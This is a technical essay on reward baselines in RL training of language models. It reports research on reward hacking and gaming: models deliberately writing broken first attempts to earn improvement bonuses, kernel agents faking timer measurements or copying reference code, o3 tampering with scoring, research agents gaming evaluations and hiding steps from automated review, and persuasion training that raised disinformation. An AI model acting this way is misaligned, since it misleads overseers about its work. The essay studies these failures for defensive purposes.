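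Garg and colleagues' results fit a small effect. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Training problems | Test problems | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on. It did slightly better on mathematics after training on coding, but its gain on coding after training on mathematics was negligible.

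A fixed threshold made a much bigger difference in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, where Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems. Answers were scored only as right or wrong, so GRPO could not reinforce mistakes. But in one run, 69% of the groups of four answers were entirely right or entirely wrong, and the model learned nothing from them. Giving each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group, makes every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. Over seven runs, this raised average accuracy from 25.5% before training to 73.8%, while the group-mean version, which also divided by the standard deviation, reached 28.4%.

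For a question with a 25% success rate, Nie and colleagues calculate that the average update is about 40% larger with the fixed threshold than with the group mean. By the earlier proof, the two average updates point in the same direction for that question, so most of the difference in accuracy probably comes from how training proceeds over a limited number of steps. Doubling the group size nearly closed the gap, with accuracy at 85.8% for the fixed threshold and 81.7% for the group mean.

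Absolute rewards also reinforce bad answers, unless zero means "acceptable". If a developer trained on the raw scores of 1, 1 and 2 with no baseline, all three poor answers would get a positive update. A well-placed threshold prevents this, and a developer can add one to either kind of reward.

### Widening the gap while both answers become rarer

DPO has a different weakness. It trains on stored pairs of answers, and its loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

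−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

The loss falls whenever the difference in square brackets grows. That happens if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but also if both answers become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. In this example, the two possible results of training have the same loss:

| Answer | Quality | Probability before | Good result | Bad result |
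|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 9 | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Rejected | 7 | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Anything else | 1 | 20% | 12% | 78% |
| Average quality | | 6.6 | 7.9 | 2.7 |

In both results the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 either way, although the policy in the last column mostly writes answers worth 1.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred answer's probability. They tested for it with a task in which a model uses one token to indicate whether it agrees with a statement. After ordinary training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. They averaged the largest drop over ten runs with different prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to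 as low as 0.03. This was mostly harmless, because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

The geometry of the model explains how "Yes" can benefit. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and has a similar list for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For one-token answers, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose "No" is (1, 0.2), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The direction is then (−0.5, 0.2), and a step of that size changes the scores as follows:

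- "No" changes by 1 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.46.
- "Never" changes by 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75.
- "Yes" changes by (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.50.

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common.

Longer answers have the same problem when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. They scored each training pair by how similar the model's hidden states were for the two answers, and removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop. This worked better than adding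 a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer, the remedy that Liu, Lu and colleagues derived from worst-case planning.

Neither an absolute reward nor a win rate would favour the bad result in the table if it were computed on fresh samples. The average reward would drop from 6.6 to 2.7, and answers worth 1 would lose most of their comparisons. DPO allows the bad result because it combines a pairwise loss with stored answers, so it never scores the answers that gain probability.

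However, training on fresh samples doesn't rule out displacement in individual updates. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) proves that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is also a form of preference optimisation. Making a wrong answer less likely could therefore also make a right answer less likely if the two are very similar. GRPO differs in that it keeps sampling, so if worse answers become common, they receive low rewards in later rounds.

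### Playing safe when ahead and gambling when behind

A policy that earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has no reason to care about the margin. Imagine that it can give a safe answer, which always scores 6, or a risky one, which scores 10 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 6, so a reward equal to the score would not favour either. Under a win-or-lose reward, the better choice depends on the opponent:

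| Opponent's score | Safe answer wins | Risky answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% |

The policy should play safe against the weaker answer and gamble against the stronger one, even when this lowers its average quality. The safe answer would still be the better choice against the 5 if the risky answer scored 12 or 2, which would raise the risky answer's average to 7. The risky answer would still be the better choice against the 8 if it scored 10 or 0, which would lower its average to 5. A language model doesn't see the opponent's answer while writing its own, but training can teach it to gamble on the kinds of prompt that the opponent usually handles well.

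Some programs that play board games are indifferent to how much they win by. In the second game of a match, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move that commentators called "slack". *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) attributes such moves to the program's goal of maximizing its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. The paper found similar behaviour when AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, played the board game Hex. In one position near the end of a game, every available move had an estimated value above 0.99, so the program had little reason to choose the quickest win and sometimes delayed it.

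In Go, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so a program isn't penalised for a slack move if it still wins. The margin does matter to a user who asks a question, because it is the difference between an adequate answer and an excellent one.

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that if a program maximised its expected margin in points, a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. For example, a 10% chance of winning by 60 points and a 90% chance of losing by 5 averages +1.5, which is more than a certain half-point. Training on raw reward-model scores has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of a rare answer mistakenly scored at a million.

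Economists have studied win-or-lose incentives in contests that reward people for their rank. Theory predicts that leaders will protect their position while competitors who are behind take risks. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) tested this by comparing funds' performance in the first half of the year with the risks they took afterwards. The leading funds reduced their annualised volatility by 0.421% relative to funds in the middle, as predicted. But the trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.337%. The study suggests that managers who do badly avoid risk because they fear dismissal.

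Other evidence is mixed. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that professional competitors took the most risk when they were just behind the leaders, not when they were far behind. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for the predicted risk-taking among professional teams. Unlike a policy trained only on wins, people in contests usually have other things to lose, such as a job or a reputation. The simple theory may therefore describe such a policy better, though these studies of people can't establish that.

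Dividing by the group's standard deviation also hides margins, because it stretches small differences, as it did with PAR's rewards. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 then influence training as much as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. To avoid this, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group mean and multiplies the result by a fixed factor of 6 instead.

An absolute reward that records only success or failure also discards margins. A program that earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing them gets no credit for being easy to maintain. A relative reward can preserve the margin in full if it is the plain difference in scores.

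### Winning over the audience

When the judge is a customer or a voter, an answer can win by persuading them of something false. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training to win in this way makes language models less honest. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task they had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. In training,

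1. the model wrote two messages from the same source text,
2. twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, read both messages and chose one, and
3. the model trained on the message that the majority preferred.

Each message therefore competed with another from the same model. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o compared each test message with its source and flagged false or harmful content.

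The table shows results for the version with comments. The win rates are against the model before training, as judged by the simulated audience.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen win rate | Qwen messages flagged | Llama win rate | Llama messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
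| Populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Flagged behaviour increased in nine of the ten cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. El and Zou call the pattern Moloch's Bargain, meaning competitive success that sacrifices alignment.

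Real people also found the trained Llama model's pitches more persuasive than the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

The evidence that winning causes deception is weaker. The headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where about 49 posts in 1,024 were flagged instead of 17. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation comes from about four extra pitches, and its win rate in sales barely changed, so whatever caused the extra misrepresentation didn't help it win. On social media, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. The comparison with untrained models also can't separate the effect of selecting winners from the effect of further training on the model's own messages.

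El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average across both models and both training methods, populist rhetoric rose by 19%, misrepresentation rose by 18%, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. People who checked a sample of 100 flagged and unflagged messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though it missed some cases of unsafe encouragement. It is debatable whether populist rhetoric belongs on the list, since El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

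The design also made deception unusually safe, because the audience read only the two messages and couldn't check claims against the product description or the article. El and Zou note that real users might recognise fabrications and penalise them. The models trained for only one pass against their own messages, so the experiment doesn't show the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn of, in which rivals answer each other's exaggerations with bigger ones.

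An absolute reward from the same audience would not remove the incentive to make things up. If each simulated customer rated a pitch out of 10 and making up a silicone case raised the rating, the seller would still be rewarded for doing so. Competition can make the pressure last longer, though, because a seller who needs only a rating of 8 can stop once an honest pitch achieves it, while one who has to beat a rival may not be able to stop there.

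### Stopping at good enough

With a saturating reward, a policy can stop improving its answers once they are far enough ahead of the reference. Under PAR, an answer 2 points ahead of the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and an answer 3 points ahead gets 0.95. If writing the better answer adds 0.1 to the KL penalty, the improvement isn't worth making, because it adds only 0.07 to the reward. With a raw score, the same improvement would add 1 point.

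The saturating reward prevents a little reward hacking if the extra point comes from padding or some other trick, but it sacrifices a real improvement for the user if the point comes from a clearer explanation or a better-chosen example. The reward for the extra point is the same in both cases, so a developer who lowers the reference to prevent more hacking also gives up more genuine quality.

The effect of the ceiling depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose one answer is 2 points ahead of the reference, another is 6 points ahead, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy under PAR writes the better answer only about three times as often as the other. With β = 0.01, it writes it more than 100,000 times as often, because even a small difference in reward outweighs such a weak penalty. PAR with a weak penalty therefore still leads to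 the best answer in theory, but training may never get there because the updates become small and noise in the reward can hide the remaining signal.

Go programs run into this difficulty during play. *SAI* (2019) observes that when a program is almost certain to win or lose, its estimated win rate can't distinguish good moves from poor ones. The paper compares this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which a learning signal becomes too weak to be useful. It models the win rate as a sigmoid of the predicted lead in points. With a steepness of 0.5, the sigmoid gives a win rate of 99.8% for a move that leads to a 12-point advantage and 99.995% for one that leads to a 20-point advantage.

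SAI solves this by adding or subtracting virtual points to make the game close again. If it gives the opponent 12 extra points, the estimated win rates of the two moves become 50% and 98%, and the better one is easy to identify. The equivalent for a language model is to raise the reference as the policy improves. That restores the incentive to write better answers, but also the incentive to exploit the reward model at higher scores.

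Garg and colleagues built a similar change into CoRPO, whose baseline follows the group mean once most answers are good. They argue that a fixed threshold alone would not move the policy from good answers to optimal ones. That would be true if the threshold capped the reward. But by the earlier proof, a threshold that is only subtracted from the reward can slow progress without changing which policy is best.

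Any bounded reward can impose a ceiling, including one based on absolute quality. If a developer caps raw scores at 8, the policy gets no extra reward for turning an 8 into a 9. On a prompt where the starting model already scores 8, no improvement is rewarded. Using a separate reference for each prompt avoids this problem. Uncapped scores and uncapped differences have no ceiling, but they also lack the protection a cap gives against reward hacking.

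## How a trained system can lower or distort its own baseline

When a reward equals a score minus a baseline, a policy can increase it by raising the score or lowering the baseline. A policy that scores 7 against a baseline of 5 can gain 2 points by writing an answer worth 9 or by getting the baseline down to 3. The reward is the same in both cases, but the developer wants the better answer.

A problem arises when the reward gives the system credit for lowering the baseline. The ways it can do so depend on what it has access to. It may produce the reference output, run code on the machine that takes the measurement, set future baselines through its own past results, or act in the world whose state serves as the baseline.

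### Failing the first attempt

When a model trains to correct its own answers, the obvious way to reward improvement is r₂ − r₁, the second attempt's reward minus the first's. If the model is right 60% of the time at first and 70% after revising, its average reward is 0.10. If it always gives a wrong first answer and still ends up right 70% of the time, its average reward rises to 0.70, though its final answers are no better. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn that this reward may lead a model to spoil its first attempt intentionally.

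SCoRe, the method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, pays for both attempts and adds the difference as a bonus. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α) · r₁ + (1 + α) · r₂

When α is above 1, as the paper recommends, the weight on the first attempt is negative. If α is 2, two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. If a model were credited with the whole sum for its first attempt, it would earn the most by withholding an answer it knew until the second.

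SCoRe avoids this by attaching the bonus to the second attempt. According to Cho and colleagues, it computes the reward for each attempt independently, so the first attempt gets credit only for r₁. For the second attempt, r₁ is then a fixed number. As proved earlier, subtracting a fixed number changes nothing, so the bonus amounts to multiplying the reward for a right second answer by 1 + α.

Before this stage, SCoRe has another that trains only the second attempt and holds the first in place with a strong KL penalty:

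r₂ − β₂ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the KL term covering only the first attempt

The paper uses this penalty because, under ordinary training, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then repeat it. The penalty also guards against sabotage, because a policy that made deliberate mistakes would move far from the starting model's usual first answers.

The results show no sign that the model learned to give worse first answers to earn the bonus. On 500 mathematics problems, SCoRe raised the first-attempt accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, from 52.6% to 60.0% and its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 64.4%. Without the bonus, first-attempt accuracy was also 60.0% and second-attempt accuracy was 62.6%, so the bonus improved second attempts without making first attempts worse. On a coding test with a different model, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%,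 a difference of about two problems.

The constraint failed when Cho and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. Training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first 93% of the time, so holding the first answer in place held the second there too. Cho and colleagues replaced the constraint with a reward that, for two attempts, is

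γ · r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − (1 − γ) · r₁

With γ set to 0.5, the total reward is the second answer's score minus half the first's, and both attempts are credited with that total. The paper says this prevents the first answer from collapsing, but it only halves the incentive to spoil it. Two right answers earn 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one still earns 1. The method probably works because small models repeat themselves, so a better first answer usually means a better second one. Improving the first answer raises the total as long as each point gained there adds more than half a point to the second. A model that could revise well from any starting point would lose this protection.

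### Deliberate errors in chart code

Deliberate first-attempt errors turned up in 2026, when Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. After its first attempt, the model sees the chart its code drew, or an error message, and revises the code. The researchers compared versions of this reward, in which scores run from 0 to 1:

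r₂ + γ · r₁ + η · (1 if r₂ > r₁, otherwise 0)

The table gives results on a chart benchmark, with scores out of 100.

| γ | η | First attempts that run | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

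A bonus of 0.1 for beating the first attempt was enough to make the model's first attempts much worse. More than a third of the first programs no longer ran, and Tang and colleagues describe the model as deliberately producing extremely poor code. Scores on the second attempts barely changed. A developer who looked only at the share of charts that improved would have thought the model had learned to correct itself.

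Rewarding the first score as well (the last row) stopped the sabotage, but the model went back to repeating itself. Some incentive for sabotage also remained, because any improvement, however small, earns the full bonus. A flaw that lowers the first score by 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.005, but fixing it can earn 0.1. The model evidently didn't find that strategy during training. Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the model's weakness at revising. Before reinforcement learning, its revisions made working charts slightly worse on average, so leaving the code alone was safer.

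Training the model only on its revisions in a first stage worked better. For each chart, the training program sampled one first attempt and eight revisions of it. All eight share the same r₁, so it cancels from their advantages and no revision can gain by lowering it. The share of charts improved rose to 14.4%. A second stage then trained both attempts on the final score alone, which brought the second score to 86.0 with 12.1% of charts improved. With the rewards for the first score and for improvement added back to that second stage, the model repeated its code 81.1% of the time.

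### Interfering with the clock

Suppose a new program and the reference program both actually take 10 milliseconds, and the reward is the reference's recorded time divided by the new program's. The new program can raise its reward from 1 to 20 by making the timer record either 0.5 milliseconds for itself or 200 for the reference. Lowering its own recorded time is especially effective because the ratio grows without limit as that time approaches zero. If the reward were the difference between the two times, lowering its own time could never raise the reward above 10 milliseconds.

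Most documented cases involve kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. During the early training of *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) ran work where the timer didn't measure it, for an apparent 18-fold speed-up. Others returned a placeholder and left the real computation for the correctness check, made the problem smaller, or reused stored results. After the researchers fixed the timing and added other checks, the average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

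*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernel-writing agents, rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common exploit, at 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. Other exploits interfered with the timing, with 3.3% of submissions replacing the functions that measure time and 2.5% hiding work from the timer.

OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (2025) summarises tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In one task, where an agent has to make a kernel run faster, METR found that o3 had successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing timer calls so that they recorded a minimal time. Across all tasks, METR detected attempted reward hacking in only about 1% of runs. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports a higher figure for *GSO*,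 a set of code-optimisation tasks, where a majority vote of repeated GPT-5 judgements classed on average about 30% of a model's solutions as hacks.

These rates count different things, and the last includes hacks of every kind, so they don't show whether the problem is growing. Only the *CUDA-L1* figure clearly comes from a system being trained on a speed-up reward, and o3's behaviour in a test doesn't show which reward led to it. Falsifying either time makes the comparison wrong, but in most of these cases the program falsified its own time and not the reference's, probably because it controlled its own code.

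A system can also submit the baseline as its own work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack. One calls the standard routine that the new kernel was supposed to replace, and others add a custom kernel that does nothing useful. The output is correct, but the speed-up is about 1, which means no improvement. A copy of the reference is still worth submitting if code that fails earns 0.

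*Kevin* (2025) describes how training can amplify a model's habit of copying or calling the reference program. An early, smaller model often did this. When it couldn't write a correct kernel, the copies were likely to be the only outputs with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards enlarged their advantage. In a group of eight with a single non-zero reward, that output gets an advantage of about 2.6, whether the reward is 1 or 0.01. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it still rewrote only the easy steps and left the ones that needed more computation to PyTorch, the software library behind the reference programs. They then gave a reward of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

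Taking the logarithm of the speed-up would reduce the reward for an exact copy to zero. That helps only if failed code earns at least zero. If failure earns −1, a model that can't do the task is again better off copying.

### When good results raise the bar

If this year's result becomes next year's target, doing well now makes the next reward harder to earn. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose an agent that can already score 10 starts from a baseline of 5 and earns a bonus of 1 whenever it beats its previous score. It earns one bonus if it goes straight to 10, but five if it scores 6, 7, 8, 9 and then 10, which gives users worse results for four rounds.

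Rewarding the plain difference is less harmful here. Over the five rounds, the differences add up to the last score minus the first baseline, which is +5 by either route. The agent still benefits from holding back if high scores take effort, since early effort adds nothing to the total. Rewarding gains and ignoring losses is worse, because an agent that alternates between 5 and 10 can earn 5 points every second round indefinitely. The coverage reward that Huang, Hou and colleagues gave their search agent avoids this by comparing each result with the best so far rather than the latest.

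Group averages and running averages also change with a policy's results, but they don't normally create a ratchet, because no answer gets credit for keeping later baselines low. A ratchet needs a reward that spans several rounds, as it would if a developer scored a long-running agent each week against the week before. It is unclear whether AI systems hold back for this reason. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but OpenAI adds that such behaviour wouldn't necessarily be detectable.

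People who are rewarded for improving on a baseline do manipulate it. In 2007 and 2008, the operator of New England's power grid paid large customers to draw less electricity than usual. According to an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a customer's baseline was its average load for each hour of the day. Some customers were paper mills with their own generators. Suppose a mill uses 30 megawatts and generates 20, so it draws 10 from the grid. If it turns its generator down to 12 while the operator is setting the baseline, its draw rises to 18. Once the generator is back to normal, the mill appears to have cut its demand by 8 megawatts, although it still uses 30.

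The law firm Akin Gump explains in *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England* (2013) that the scheme involved turning down on-site generation when this made no economic sense. Participants took the loss to receive payments later. FERC (2013) reported that its enforcement staff had concluded Rumford Paper kept its baseline from changing appreciably for over six months. Consumers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never occurred, and Rumford received $2.84 million of that.

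Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty and to give up its profits, but FERC's staff accepted about $3.04 million in all because the company was bankrupt, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013). FERC also fined a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, $5 million, though Lincoln denied intentionally creating a misleading baseline. The consultancy behind the Rumford scheme had to pay $7.5 million and its managing member $1.25 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

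### Comparing the world with what might have been

Sometimes the baseline is a state of the world. A developer who wants a robot to fetch a box without breaking things on the way can subtract a penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s the actual state of the world, s′ the baseline state, d a measure of how far apart they are, and β the strength of the penalty. One such measure, relative reachability, considers every possible state and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it costs a lot.

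The researchers compared three baselines in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. These were the results for a version of relative reachability that also counts how long each state takes to reach:

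| Baseline state | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Agent takes the sushi off the belt | Agent saves the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, including those that people cause. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent intervenes to prevent the person from eating it.

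The inaction baseline fixes that, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose this departure costs 1 point per step and 18 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 18 = 32 points, while putting it back on the belt after two steps earns 50 − 2 = 48. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, where the agent collects its reward and then undoes the good it did to bring the world back in line with the baseline.

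The stepwise inaction baseline restarts from the previous state at every step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and can't cancel that penalty by breaking the vase later.

This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the baseline already includes the broken vase, because doing nothing for one more step would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures after each action, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the actual state, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

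The repaired version still lets an agent benefit from a bad default. In the paper's example, an agent is driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash at any moment. The baseline therefore always includes a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The action that first put the car on the road should have carried a penalty, but every later action is compared with a very low baseline. Following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, though such a default is hard to define for every task. The experiments also relied on a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened, and the researchers chose β using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see.

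### Defences and their gaps

The simplest protection is to freeze the baseline before training, as s3 did when it computed the plain search's accuracy in advance. The policy then can't change the baseline during training. However, freezing also preserves any distortion already in the baseline. In the Lincoln case, FERC recounts the allegation that the mill first inflated its baseline and then offered reductions at the minimum price "in order to freeze the inflated baseline". An AI system could similarly distort its baseline if its developer measured it from the system's own behaviour and the system had reason to perform badly during the measurement.

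A frozen baseline can also become outdated. In the sushi world, the baseline is the starting state, and the agent interferes because the world has changed since then. Running times have a similar problem, since they vary with what else a processor is doing and whether it has warmed up. *CUDA-L1* therefore reruns the reference program alongside each new one, in random order, on a processor that does nothing else. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the new program's code could again affect the baseline.

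Developers can protect the baseline by computing it where the system can't alter it. *SOL-ExecBench* compares the speed of kernels with the limits of the hardware, which no program can change. Its agents still cheated, because the benchmark also has to time each new kernel, and that measurement remained open to tampering.

*CUDA-L1* tries to protect both halves with several checks. The timer waits until all the work has finished, and the output must be a real result, not a placeholder. If the speed-up is above 3 or more than twice the previous record, the program runs again on another processor, and the two results must agree to within 10%. The rerun catches noise, but a program that exploits the timer on one processor will probably exploit it on the next. After a large jump in reward, a second model inspects the code, with the three most similar known hacks as examples. These examples are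 of limited use against a new hack, and it was outside users who discovered the placeholder trick.

The researchers also clip rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so that no single result dominates training. A fake 20-times speed-up then earns less than it would have, but still as much as the best honest work. They justify the threshold by saying that a 1.5-times speed-up is already significant. This confuses standard deviations with multiples of speed, because the speed-up at which clipping starts depends on how widely the rewards vary.

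Finally, a developer can reward the final score as well as the improvement. The table compares the earlier model, which is right 60% of the time at first and 70% after revising, with one that always fails its first attempt.

| Reward | Honest first attempt | Spoiled first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| r₂ − r₁ | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| r₂ + 0.5 · (r₂ − r₁) | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 · r₁ + r₂ + 0.5 · (r₂ − r₁) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
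| r₁ + r₂ + 0.5 · (r₂ − r₁) | 1.35 | 1.05 |

Adding the final score to the reward (second row) protects the final answer, but it doesn't make an honest first attempt the better choice. With the difference alone, spoiling the first attempt raises the reward even if it lowers the second attempt's accuracy by up to 60 points. With the final score added, spoiling raises the reward only if the second attempt loses less than 20 points. This matches the result from Tang and colleagues, whose reward already included the full final score. First attempts got much worse, while second attempts stayed good.

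The model has an incentive to spoil its first attempt unless the developer rewards the first score with at least as much weight as the bonus subtracts. When the two weights are equal, as in the third row, r₁ cancels and the reward is 1.5 · r₂, which no longer compares the two attempts or gives any extra reward for revising. When the weight on r₁ is larger, the reward is a weighted sum of two absolute scores, and a model can do well by getting the answer right once and repeating it.

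## Weak and badly chosen references

A baseline can mislead even when nobody tampers with it. A developer may choose a poor one carelessly, or because it makes their own method look good.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often report an improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. This measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

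The ceiling usually comes from training with information that would be missing in practice, such as the correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics training under an AI judge with and without an opposing critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with training on correct answers. The critic added 2.1 points, or 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Both figures are accurate, and Kenton and colleagues call the absolute effect small.

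The percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Here is the same method, with the same ceiling, measured from other starting points:

| Baseline accuracy | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | 1.1 | 30% |
| 72.6% | 2.1 | 45% |
| 71.6% | 3.1 | 54% |
| 69.6% | 5.1 | 66% |
| 0% | 74.7 | 97% |

Lowering the baseline adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which always raises PGR if the method falls short of the ceiling. An error of a point is realistic, since the lower end of the baseline's 95% interval is 0.9 points below the estimate. PGR also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling were a perfect score of 100%, the critic's 2.1-point gain would close only 8% of the gap.

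Kenton and colleagues used the baseline's peak accuracy, which is a demanding comparison. That accuracy fell later in training, so comparing final models would have produced a larger PGR.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used PGR to score AI agents that do alignment research. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A PGR of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it matched a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

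The agents could not change the baseline or the ceiling, but they inflated the method's score by exploiting patterns in the data that gave away the labels, keeping the luckiest of many random seeds, and working out test answers from changes in the score they received. The researchers had predicted none of this, so they tested two of the agents' methods on other datasets. The best one still worked, but the other failed on coding. A third method, applied to Anthropic's production training, improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

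The human score of 0.23 is also a fairly weak reference. People reached it by tuning existing methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones, worked for 800 hours in total and could check their test scores as often as they liked. The comparison shows that the agents made fast progress on this measure, but not how far people would have got with the same resources.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set similar agents to work on problems such as deception and sycophancy. It describes another way to game an evaluation, in which an agent hides a step, such as using benchmark data, so that its method passes an automated review.

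### A baseline that contains part of the effect

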